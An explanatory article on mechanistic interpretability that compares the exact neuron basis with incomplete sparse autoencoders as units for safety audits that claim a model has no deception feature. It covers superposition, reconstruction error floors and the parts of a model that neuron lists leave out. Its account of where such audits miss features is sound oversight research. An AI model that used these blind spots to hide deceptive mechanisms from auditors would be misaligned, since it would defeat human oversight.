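# Complete neuron bases, incomplete sparse autoencoders, and claims that a dangerous feature is absent

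## What are neurons, features and sparse autoencoders, and why list every unit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations a neural network uses to produce its outputs. Researchers break a network into small units, find out what each unit responds to and contributes, and try to use this to explain the network's behaviour. For large language models, much of this work has used either the model's own neurons or the units of a sparse autoencoder, a separate and much simpler network that researchers train to re-describe the model's internal states.

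The choice between neurons and sparse autoencoders matters for safety audits because they cover different amounts of the model. To establish that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, for example, an auditor needs to know which parts of the model the search has covered.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, then computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

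Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each token position as a residual stream: a running sum to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron").

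Attention moves information between positions. In "The parents near the car are", only attention can carry the plural from "parents" forward to the position where the model predicts "are". Each attention block has several heads working in parallel. A head takes information from the residual stream at some positions and adds it to the stream at another.

The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of that longer vector separately, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down projection, to get back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector, read after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. If $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the matching column of the down projection, then, biases aside,

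$$m = \sum_j h_j w_j$$

A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, which varies from token to token (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Many recent models use a gated version of the block, which applies the nonlinear function to one projection of the input and multiplies the result, coordinate by coordinate, by a second projection. Activations can then be strongly negative as well as positive, so the same neuron can add its vector in one context and subtract it in another. Some researchers therefore count each neuron as two "poles".

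An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are a hundred times as many neurons in earlier layers as the stream has dimensions to carry their output. Together, all the model's neurons form the neuron basis. The architecture fixes this basis, so nobody has to learn it afterwards. It covers only the MLP blocks, because attention heads have no neurons in this sense.

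### Features and superposition

A feature is something the model represents, for instance that the text is in Arabic or that the subject of the sentence is plural. Researchers have struggled to find a more precise definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and advised against settling on one too early. Most researchers do assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The familiar evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

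Which directions, though? In the residual stream, theory gives no reason to prefer the coordinate axes. One could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that connects to it, and get a model with different coordinates and exactly the same outputs. The hidden layer of the MLP block doesn't allow this, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would change the result. Researchers say that the hidden layer has a privileged basis, meaning a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out, and that the residual stream has none. (Practice is a little messier. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the stream's coordinates do carry some special significance, and provisionally blamed the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm, which rescales each dimension separately.)

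A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. When they don't align, the main explanation has been superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The smallest example puts two features in one dimension, with the first pointing in the positive direction and the second in the negative. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the stored number is 1. The readout applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the stored number for the first feature and to its negative for the second. This turns 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, the correct values. If both features are active with strength 1, the stored number is 0 and both are lost, so the scheme works well when the features rarely occur together.

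*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can find such schemes on its own. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to compress synthetic data with 20 features of declining importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct it. A linear network always kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU on the output did the same when the features were usually active. As the features became rarer, it stored extra ones, first in opposed pairs like the one above and then in more elaborate arrangements. The researchers cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

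Real networks contain neurons that look like the product of such packing. These neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

Superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons, as a calculation in the same paper shows. The calculation uses a model with one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two contexts, the model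 always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though nothing in the example is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training language models with very sparse activations would not by itself give them readable neurons, and they turned to re-describing ordinary models after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

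A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes activations from one place in a model and tries to rebuild each of them from a few units out of a large set. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of non-negative numbers, one per unit:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then gives every unit a direction $d_i$ in activation space and adds the directions up, each in proportion to its number:

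$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise the average, over many activations, of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active unit, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

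Each unit, together with its direction, is a latent, and the full set of latents is a dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", which presumes that they match something the model represents. A dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so in principle infinitely many combinations of latents add up to the same vector. Only the sparsity requirement narrows the choice. This problem is known as compressed sensing, and solving it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that the computation required can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. An SAE only approximates the solution. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model's own layers could never extract from the activations.

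Towards Monosemanticity shows why sparse autoencoders caught on. It trained them on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation samples. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active. Holding the latent at a high value made the model more likely to produce Arabic text. No single neuron did the same job. A search through every neuron's 20 strongest examples found only one in Arabic, on a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English. The latent's direction had noticeable weight on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An auditor who checked every neuron in the usual way, by reading its top examples, would probably not have learned that the model represented Arabic script.

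Eight months later Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in text in several languages. Researchers choose the number of latents before training a dictionary, and the one-layer study alone used sizes from 512 to 131,072. A list of every latent is therefore complete only relative to the chosen size.

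What the dictionary fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, the activation minus its rebuilt version:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

The error can remain even when the dictionary has enough directions to rebuild the activation perfectly. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the dictionary has one latent of length 1 along each axis, the biases are zero and $\lambda$ is 2. With latent activations $p$ and $q$, the loss is $(3-p)^2 + (1-q)^2 + 2p + 2q$, which is smallest at $p = 2$ and $q = 0$. The rebuilt vector is (2, 0) and the error is (1, 1), because the sparsity penalty set the weaker component to zero and shrank the stronger one.

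### The case for a complete list

Testing can show that a model deceived someone in a particular conversation, but not that it never will, because nobody can try every input. Elhage and colleagues proposed a way around this in their superposition paper. If researchers could identify every feature in a model, they would have what the paper calls a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the computation, a term from logic meaning "for every". A statement about all possible behaviour would become a statement about every item on a finite list, which someone could check. The paper adds that a complete list would help with "unknown unknowns", since an auditor who reads everything may find a problem that nobody thought to test for.

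Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, linked the proposal to claims that safety researchers would like to be able to make, such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually measures average performance over a set of examples, but "never" must hold even in the worst case, on inputs unlike anything in the test set. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over, and so a way to make claims about all of a model's behaviour, if they first solved superposition and the problem of scale. He called the idea vague and highly speculative.

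Superposition makes it hard to list every feature in a network. Without it, listing the features of a network with a privileged basis would mean listing the neurons. If there were no privileged basis either, one could still find an interpretable direction, subtract it from the activations, and repeat until nothing remained. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so subtracting one feature also removes part of others. Elhage and colleagues described three possible solutions: build models without superposition, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two approaches. They also warned against settling for a partial account that works on a narrow range of inputs. A claim about safety has to hold on all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

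This approach later became known as "enumerative safety". *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a paper on policy and technology, describes it as passing a model if all of its features are safe and desirable for the task, and failing it if any feature is harmful or has unknown behaviour. Passing a model therefore requires understanding every feature as well as having a complete list.

A complete list of features would make it easy to say that a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, but Elhage and colleagues, who proposed the approach, noted that this isn't quite the claim anyone needs. A model that represents the world will represent deception, because the world contains it. For example, a model that can summarise a spy novel has to keep track of who is lying to whom. They suggested that it would be more useful to claim that features for deceptive behaviour play no part in certain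 circuits. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that together produce some behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet does have latents related to deception, power-seeking and treachery, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

That makes the task considerably larger, because the auditor now needs the list, a way to recognise every item on it that has to do with deception, and a reliable account of what each of those items connects to. It is hard to say whether even these would support a claim of absence. Meanwhile, the laboratories that did most to pursue complete understanding have shifted their effort to other work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering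 to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

### Two imperfect lists

Anyone who wants to check every unit must first choose which kind of unit to check. A list of neurons is complete by construction, since everything an MLP block adds to the residual stream is a sum over its neurons, but individual neurons have been hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in the one-layer study in 2023 scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project the same year could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

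That picture changed in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that superposition was ever the right explanation for polysemantic neurons. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though the figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026), likewise finds neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can do well on that measure and still fire in unrelated settings. For example, one neuron in the paper promotes the token "John"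 in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in text about the John who wrote the fourth Gospel.

So neurons are probably much easier to read than the field believed when it moved away from them. But for an audit that must cover everything, the poles that nobody can yet explain matter more than the average. Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4% of poles are not yet understood. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that is at least 40,000 poles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to his essay, adds that larger models need more neurons on each token, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

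Dictionaries, unlike neurons, are incomplete. Researchers found latents far easier to read than neurons when they first compared them, but the latents add up to only an approximation of the activation the model computes with. In Claude 3 Sonnet, that approximation missed as much as 35% of the variance. An auditor who read all 34 million latents would not have examined the missing part. The auditor also can't list it as one more labeled unit, because the reconstruction error is a different vector on every token.

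## In what sense is the neuron basis complete?

For an audit, a set of units is complete if the units sum exactly to the model's activations on every input. Neurons meet this definition for the MLP blocks, and the proof takes one line of algebra. Many other sets of units also meet it, and most of them are useless, so completeness can't be the only reason to care about neurons.

### Why nothing is left over

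Start with a plain MLP block. Leaving out biases, and writing $x$ for the residual vector after normalisation, the block computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function that acts on each coordinate separately. To multiply a matrix by a vector, one scales each column of the matrix by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the results. So the second step is already a sum over neurons:

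$$m = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\,w_j$$

Here $k_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, the input weights of neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) writes the block in this form and studies the terms one at a time. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which gives 36,864 terms per token.

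Gated blocks need one more matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several kinds, including the one that Llama models now use:

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. (Gated blocks predicted missing text slightly better than plain ones. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence".) Each neuron now has two input vectors, $g_j$ from the gate matrix and $u_j$ from the other, and the output is again a sum:

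$$m = \sum_j \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)\,w_j$$

For example, if $g_j \cdot x$ is 2 and $u_j \cdot x$ is −3, Swish gives 1.76, the activation is −5.28, and the neuron subtracts 5.28 times $w_j$ from the residual stream.

Both derivations hold for any $x$, so the sum is correct on ordinary text, on a jailbreak prompt and on random characters, apart from rounding error. A dictionary has no such guarantee, so researchers have to measure its reconstruction error on a sample of text, and the error may be larger on text unlike the sample.

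### Exactness alone is cheap

Suppose a block has two neurons with activations 3 and 1. Its output is $3w_1 + w_2$, which is also

$$2\,(w_1 + w_2) + 1\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

This describes the same output with two new units, whose activations are 2 and 1 and whose output vectors are the sum and the difference of the old ones. It has no error either. In general, for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,h = (W_{\text{out}}R^{-1})(R\,h)$$

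so one can rotate the activations however one likes, correct for it in the next matrix, and get another complete list of units. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) includes a numerical check of this identity on a small ReLU network, where the two versions agreed to about 14 decimal places. There are infinitely many such lists. If exactness were all an auditor needed, a random rotation would do as well as the neurons.

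The neuron basis differs from its rotations because the nonlinearity is applied to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have ReLU inputs of 3 and −1, so their activations are 3 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they can become 1.41 and −2.83, depending on the direction of the rotation. The ReLU turns these into 1.41 and 0, and rotating back gives 1 and 1 instead of 3 and 0, so the rotated network computes a different function.

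*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey et al., 2022) works out which invertible matrices $A$ have a partner $B$ with $\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)$ for all $z$, meaning that one can apply $A$ before the nonlinear function and correct for it afterwards. For ReLU, the only such matrices reorder the neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), the matrices for GELU and the sigmoid also do nothing beyond reordering and rescaling. So the neuron list is unique except for order and scale. In gated blocks the sign is also a convention, because flipping both $u_j$ and $w_j$ leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. An auditor therefore can't attach meaning to which of a neuron's two poles is the positive one.

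The residual stream and the vectors inside the attention blocks allow rotations. The transformer design in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) rotates both, but it can only shuffle the neurons in the MLP's hidden layer.

This is useful for audits. A neuron's activation depends on the input through two numbers, $g_j \cdot x$ and $u_j \cdot x$, so one can prove things about it from the weights alone. For example, Swish never falls below −0.28, so whenever $g_j \cdot x$ is negative, the activation's magnitude is at most $0.28\,|u_j \cdot x|$. A unit from a rotated list has no input weights of its own, so computing it requires computing every neuron it mixes, which could be the whole layer.

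*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the input and output vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 language models, without running any text through the models. Some neurons respond to a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, while others respond to a direction and remove it. The first kind is common in the early and middle layers, and the last layers tend towards the second. The comparison gives a rough idea of what each neuron does, including neurons that a sample of text might never activate, but it doesn't tell an auditor what the direction means.

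Some evidence also suggests that trained models use the special axes. Geva and colleagues took 120 neurons from GPT-2 and listed the 30 vocabulary items that each neuron's output vector promoted most. Annotators could connect 37% of those items to a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In a second model the figures were 55% and 23%. Randomly rotating the neuron basis would make each output vector a mixture of thousands of neurons' vectors, so it would probably look much more like the random ones. Both models are small and date from before 2022, and the test did not examine what activates each neuron.

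### What the list leaves out

Adding up all the layers, the residual stream at the end of the model is

$$r^{(L)} = r^{(0)} + \sum_i a^{(i)} + \sum_i \sum_j h^{(i)}_j\,w^{(i)}_j$$

where $i$ runs over the layers and $j$ over the neurons in each. The neuron list covers the last term. The token's starting vector $r^{(0)}$ and the attention outputs $a^{(i)}$ lie outside it.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that Arora and colleagues used to study neurons, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). An auditor who reads positive and negative activations separately has twice as many items, 917,504. The same paper's dimensions give 2.3 million neurons for the 70B model and 6.7 million for the 405B model. The table below shows where the 8B model's parameters are, calculated from the paper's dimensions.

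| Part of Llama 3.1 8B | Exact units | Number of units | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP blocks | Neurons | 458,752 | 5.6 billion |
| Attention blocks | Heads | 1,024 | 1.3 billion |
| Embedding and unembedding | One vector per vocabulary item in each | 256,000 | 1.0 billion |
| Normalisation | None | None | Under 1 million |

The neurons account for about 70% of the parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each token, the list of neurons also leaves out the router that picks the blocks.

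Attention does have exact units. Elhage and colleagues showed in their 2021 framework paper that the output of an attention block is a sum over its heads, again with no remainder. At position $p$, one head adds

$$\sum_q A_{pq}\,W_O W_V\,x_q$$

where $x_q$ is the normalised residual vector at position $q$. The matrix $W_V$ turns it into a shorter value vector, and $W_O$ maps that vector back to the width of the stream. The attention pattern $A_{pq}$ sets how much position $p$ takes from position $q$. Since the expression is a sum over source positions, one can split each head's output further, into one exact term per source position.

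But a head is a coarse unit. In Llama 3.1 8B each head moves a vector of 128 numbers, and which information those numbers carry depends on the text. Olah describes two kinds of head in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). One kind copies whatever feature it finds at the source position by writing a matching feature that makes the model output the same thing. The other takes any feature of the previous token and writes "the previous token had this feature". An auditor may accurately label a head "copies what it attends to" and still not know what it will copy in a conversation that matters. Splitting the head into its 128 value coordinates doesn't help, because no nonlinear function acts on them separately. One can rotate them freely, as in the residual stream, so they are exact only in the sense that any basis for the same space is.

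The model computes the attention pattern by scoring each pair of positions from both of their residual vectors, $x_p^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_q$, and then applying a softmax, which makes the weights for each position add up to one. The pattern is therefore not a sum of contributions. Neurons in earlier layers affect the scores through the residual stream, but each score depends on what two positions contain together, so reading the neurons one by one won't reveal which pairs will attend to each other.

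A lot can happen outside the neurons, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers that had attention blocks but no MLP blocks, so a complete list of their neurons would be empty. With two layers, these models still developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The heads let the models pick up patterns from the prompt without further training. Even a model with no layers, which only turns a token into a vector and that vector into scores for the next token, can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every transformer contains this direct path from embedding to output.

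Normalisation causes a different difficulty. Before each block, and again before the final scores, Llama models divide the residual vector by the root mean square of its entries. That number depends on everything in the stream, so a neuron's effect on the output changes with what all the other units have written. To trace each neuron's contribution to an answer, Arora and colleagues treat the normalisation factors and attention patterns as fixed at their values for that input. This is a reasonable way to study one answer, but the contributions hold only for that input. The exact sum describes what each neuron adds to the stream, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if the neuron were silent, because every later block would then receive a different input.

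### Three features in two neurons

Even inside the MLP blocks, where the list is exact, a feature may have no neuron of its own because of superposition. This objection is more serious than the earlier ones, which are about parts of the model that the list doesn't cover.

Take two gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and three features that rarely occur together. The most even way to fit three directions into two dimensions is to put them 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues found that this triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in their toy model. If feature A points along the first neuron, the activations are:

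| Active features, each at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Let C be the dangerous feature that an auditor is worried about. When C is active alone, the block adds $-0.5\,w_1 - 0.87\,w_2$ to the residual stream, and the two neurons reconstruct this exactly. But a complete list of the neurons doesn't include C, because neither neuron represents it. The first responds to all three features, the second responds to both B and C, and C's direction differs from both neurons' directions.

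Reading the poles separately helps here. When the features occur one at a time, only C makes the second neuron negative, so an auditor who looked at that pole's examples might well find C. But if B and C are active together, the second neuron is zero, and neither of its poles shows that C is present. Two neurons also have too few poles for some sets of features. In the same toy model, five sparse features in two dimensions settled into a regular pentagon, but two neurons have only four poles, so at least one feature must lack a pole of its own.

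The hidden layer of that toy model had no privileged basis, so arguably nothing in it counts as a neuron. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with ReLU neurons in the middle to compute the absolute value of each of 100 numbers using 40 neurons. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 numbers. Each neuron represented a single feature when the inputs were usually nonzero, but when they were rarely nonzero, the network represented more features than it had neurons and still computed useful approximations.

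In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its main feature, so an auditor who reads only the top examples will label the neuron with that feature alone and miss the others. The experiment used synthetic data and tiny networks, so how often this happens in real models has to be measured.

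### Reading groups of neurons

Neurons don't have to be read one at a time. C is easy to recognise from the pair because it is active when the first neuron is at about −0.5 and the second at about −0.87. Gerstner and Schütze describe this as a middle position in the field, in which a feature corresponds to a small combination of neurons, and sometimes to just one. Features also typically corresponded to sets of neurons in the toy networks with ReLU neurons.

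Arora and colleagues found groups like this in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for chat. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and identified the 257 neurons that contributed most to the answer. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including a "Texas" group of two neurons and a "capital" group of six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. So the group did roughly what its label suggests, at least on this question.

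There are too many possible groups of neurons to check them all. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons and 16 quadrillion triples. A computer that checked a million groups per second would take a little over a day to check the pairs and about 500 years to check the triples. There are about $10^{31}$ groups of six, the size of the "capital" group. Searching one layer at a time would leave far fewer groups to check, but it would have missed the "capital" group, whose neurons are spread over six layers.

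Naming the group of neurons that represents a feature isn't enough to identify it. A, B and C are all represented by the same two neurons and differ only in the proportions. An auditor who listed every pair of neurons would have one entry for all three features.

In practice, something has to guide the search. Arora and colleagues use a chosen question, which works well for explaining a known behaviour. This helps less with an unknown behaviour, because a group of neurons that matters only on inputs nobody has tried will never appear in the trace. They acknowledge that the field needs principled ways to cluster neurons.

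An auditor can also search with a sparse autoencoder trained on neuron activations. Each latent's direction specifies a proportion for each neuron, and training selects a few thousand or a few million of the possible directions. This gives the auditor a list that is short enough to read and may include C. But unlike the neurons, the latents don't add up to the activations.

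## How much do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and what is in the remainder?

Researchers have two main ways to measure how much a dictionary leaves unexplained. They compare the rebuilt activation with the original, or they substitute it for the original as the model runs and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. A dictionary can score very well on either measure and still leave out a lot.

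### Measuring the error

The usual score for the direct comparison is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The formula in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The variance of a vector here means its average squared distance from its mean. If the errors average to zero, the FVU is the average squared length of the error divided by the activation's average squared distance from its mean. Many papers instead report the variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU and is often written as $R^2$.

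Because the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a ratio of squared lengths, a small FVU can correspond to a large error. If a dictionary explains 90% of the variance, the FVU is 0.1, and since $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, a typical error is about 32% as long as the centred activation. The worst of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet missed 35% of the variance, so its typical error was about 59% as long. For a typical error to be a tenth as long as the centred activation, a dictionary must explain 99% of the variance.

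The fraction explained also depends on whether the mean activation is subtracted first. Suppose every activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 10 and a varying part of length 1 at right angles to it. A "dictionary" that always outputs the fixed vector accounts for 99% of the average squared length but none of the variance.

The FVU treats all directions alike, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. So researchers also measure how much the model's loss on ordinary text rises when they replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 0.1, the geometric mean of $p$ has fallen by about 10%.

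It's hard to know what counts as a large rise, so many papers rescale it. They compare the loss with the dictionary in place, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, to the loss after setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

It is very easy to do well on this score because the baseline sets the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with the activation set to zero, and is 2.2 with the dictionary. The dictionary then recovers 98% of the loss, even though the model gives the right token 18% less probability.

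In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a more demanding measure than the usual percentage of loss recovered. They substituted a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction for a model's activations, then estimated how much training compute a language model would need to reach the resulting loss. Their autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with activations replaced at just one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

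The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in a small model and 400 in a larger one, while the average squared error grows from 20 to 40. The FVU falls from 20% to 10%, although the squared error doubles. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one researcher's log of experiments, describes a similar effect in the middle layers. With a fixed number of active latents, variance explained rose with scale while the dictionary preserved the model's behaviour less well.

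A small reconstruction error also does not show that the latents match anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares dictionaries trained on ordinary Pythia models, a family of small open models, with dictionaries trained on versions with random weights. The reconstruction scores were similar in many settings. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score may be necessary for a good dictionary but is not sufficient.

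### A floor that larger dictionaries don't remove

Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, but the GPT-4 experiments suggest that the error doesn't go to zero, at least at any dictionary size one could train.

Gao and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. Because this fixes the number of active latents, training can minimise squared error alone, without a sparsity penalty. A TopK dictionary with one active latent would reconstruct the activation (3, 1) from the earlier example as (3, 0), no longer shrinking the strong component but still omitting the weak one.

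They trained dictionaries of many sizes on the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and divided each squared error by the error from always guessing the mean activation. The result is close to the FVU. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, they fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

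For a fixed $k$, the first term is a power law in $n$ and shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so it sets a floor that remains however large the dictionary gets.

Putting numbers into the formula, and taking the logarithms as natural, gives the share of variance that a dictionary would leave unexplained after training to convergence:

| Number of latents | 32 active | 128 active |
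| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows go well beyond the sizes OpenAI trained for the paper, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape. With 32 active latents, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor slowly, by about 6% of its value for each doubling of $k$. At the 20% floor, the error vector would be 45% as long as the centred activation.

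Gao and colleagues found that larger models within the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew. Some latents never activate, so a dictionary's nominal size can also be misleading. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were alive, compared with 93% of the 16 million in the GPT-4 dictionary.

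The constant is best read as a floor for dictionaries of a practical size, because an infinitely large dictionary could get below it. Such a dictionary could have a latent pointing in almost exactly the direction of every possible activation, so a single active latent could reconstruct any activation almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues make this point and add that the dictionary would be uninteresting because it would reveal no structure. Even an approximate version would be impractically large. If activations were spread evenly over the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, getting within 32% of every one of them with a single latent would take more than $10^{380}$ latents.

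Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but adding one made their curves fit substantially better. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise, which a dictionary of any size can hardly learn. For example, if a dictionary contains a million random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the best single match to a random vector captures about 2.3% of the vector's squared length. With a billion directions, the best match still captures only about 3.6%.

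### Dictionaries released since then

Most outside researchers work with dictionaries trained by others. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, in 2024. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

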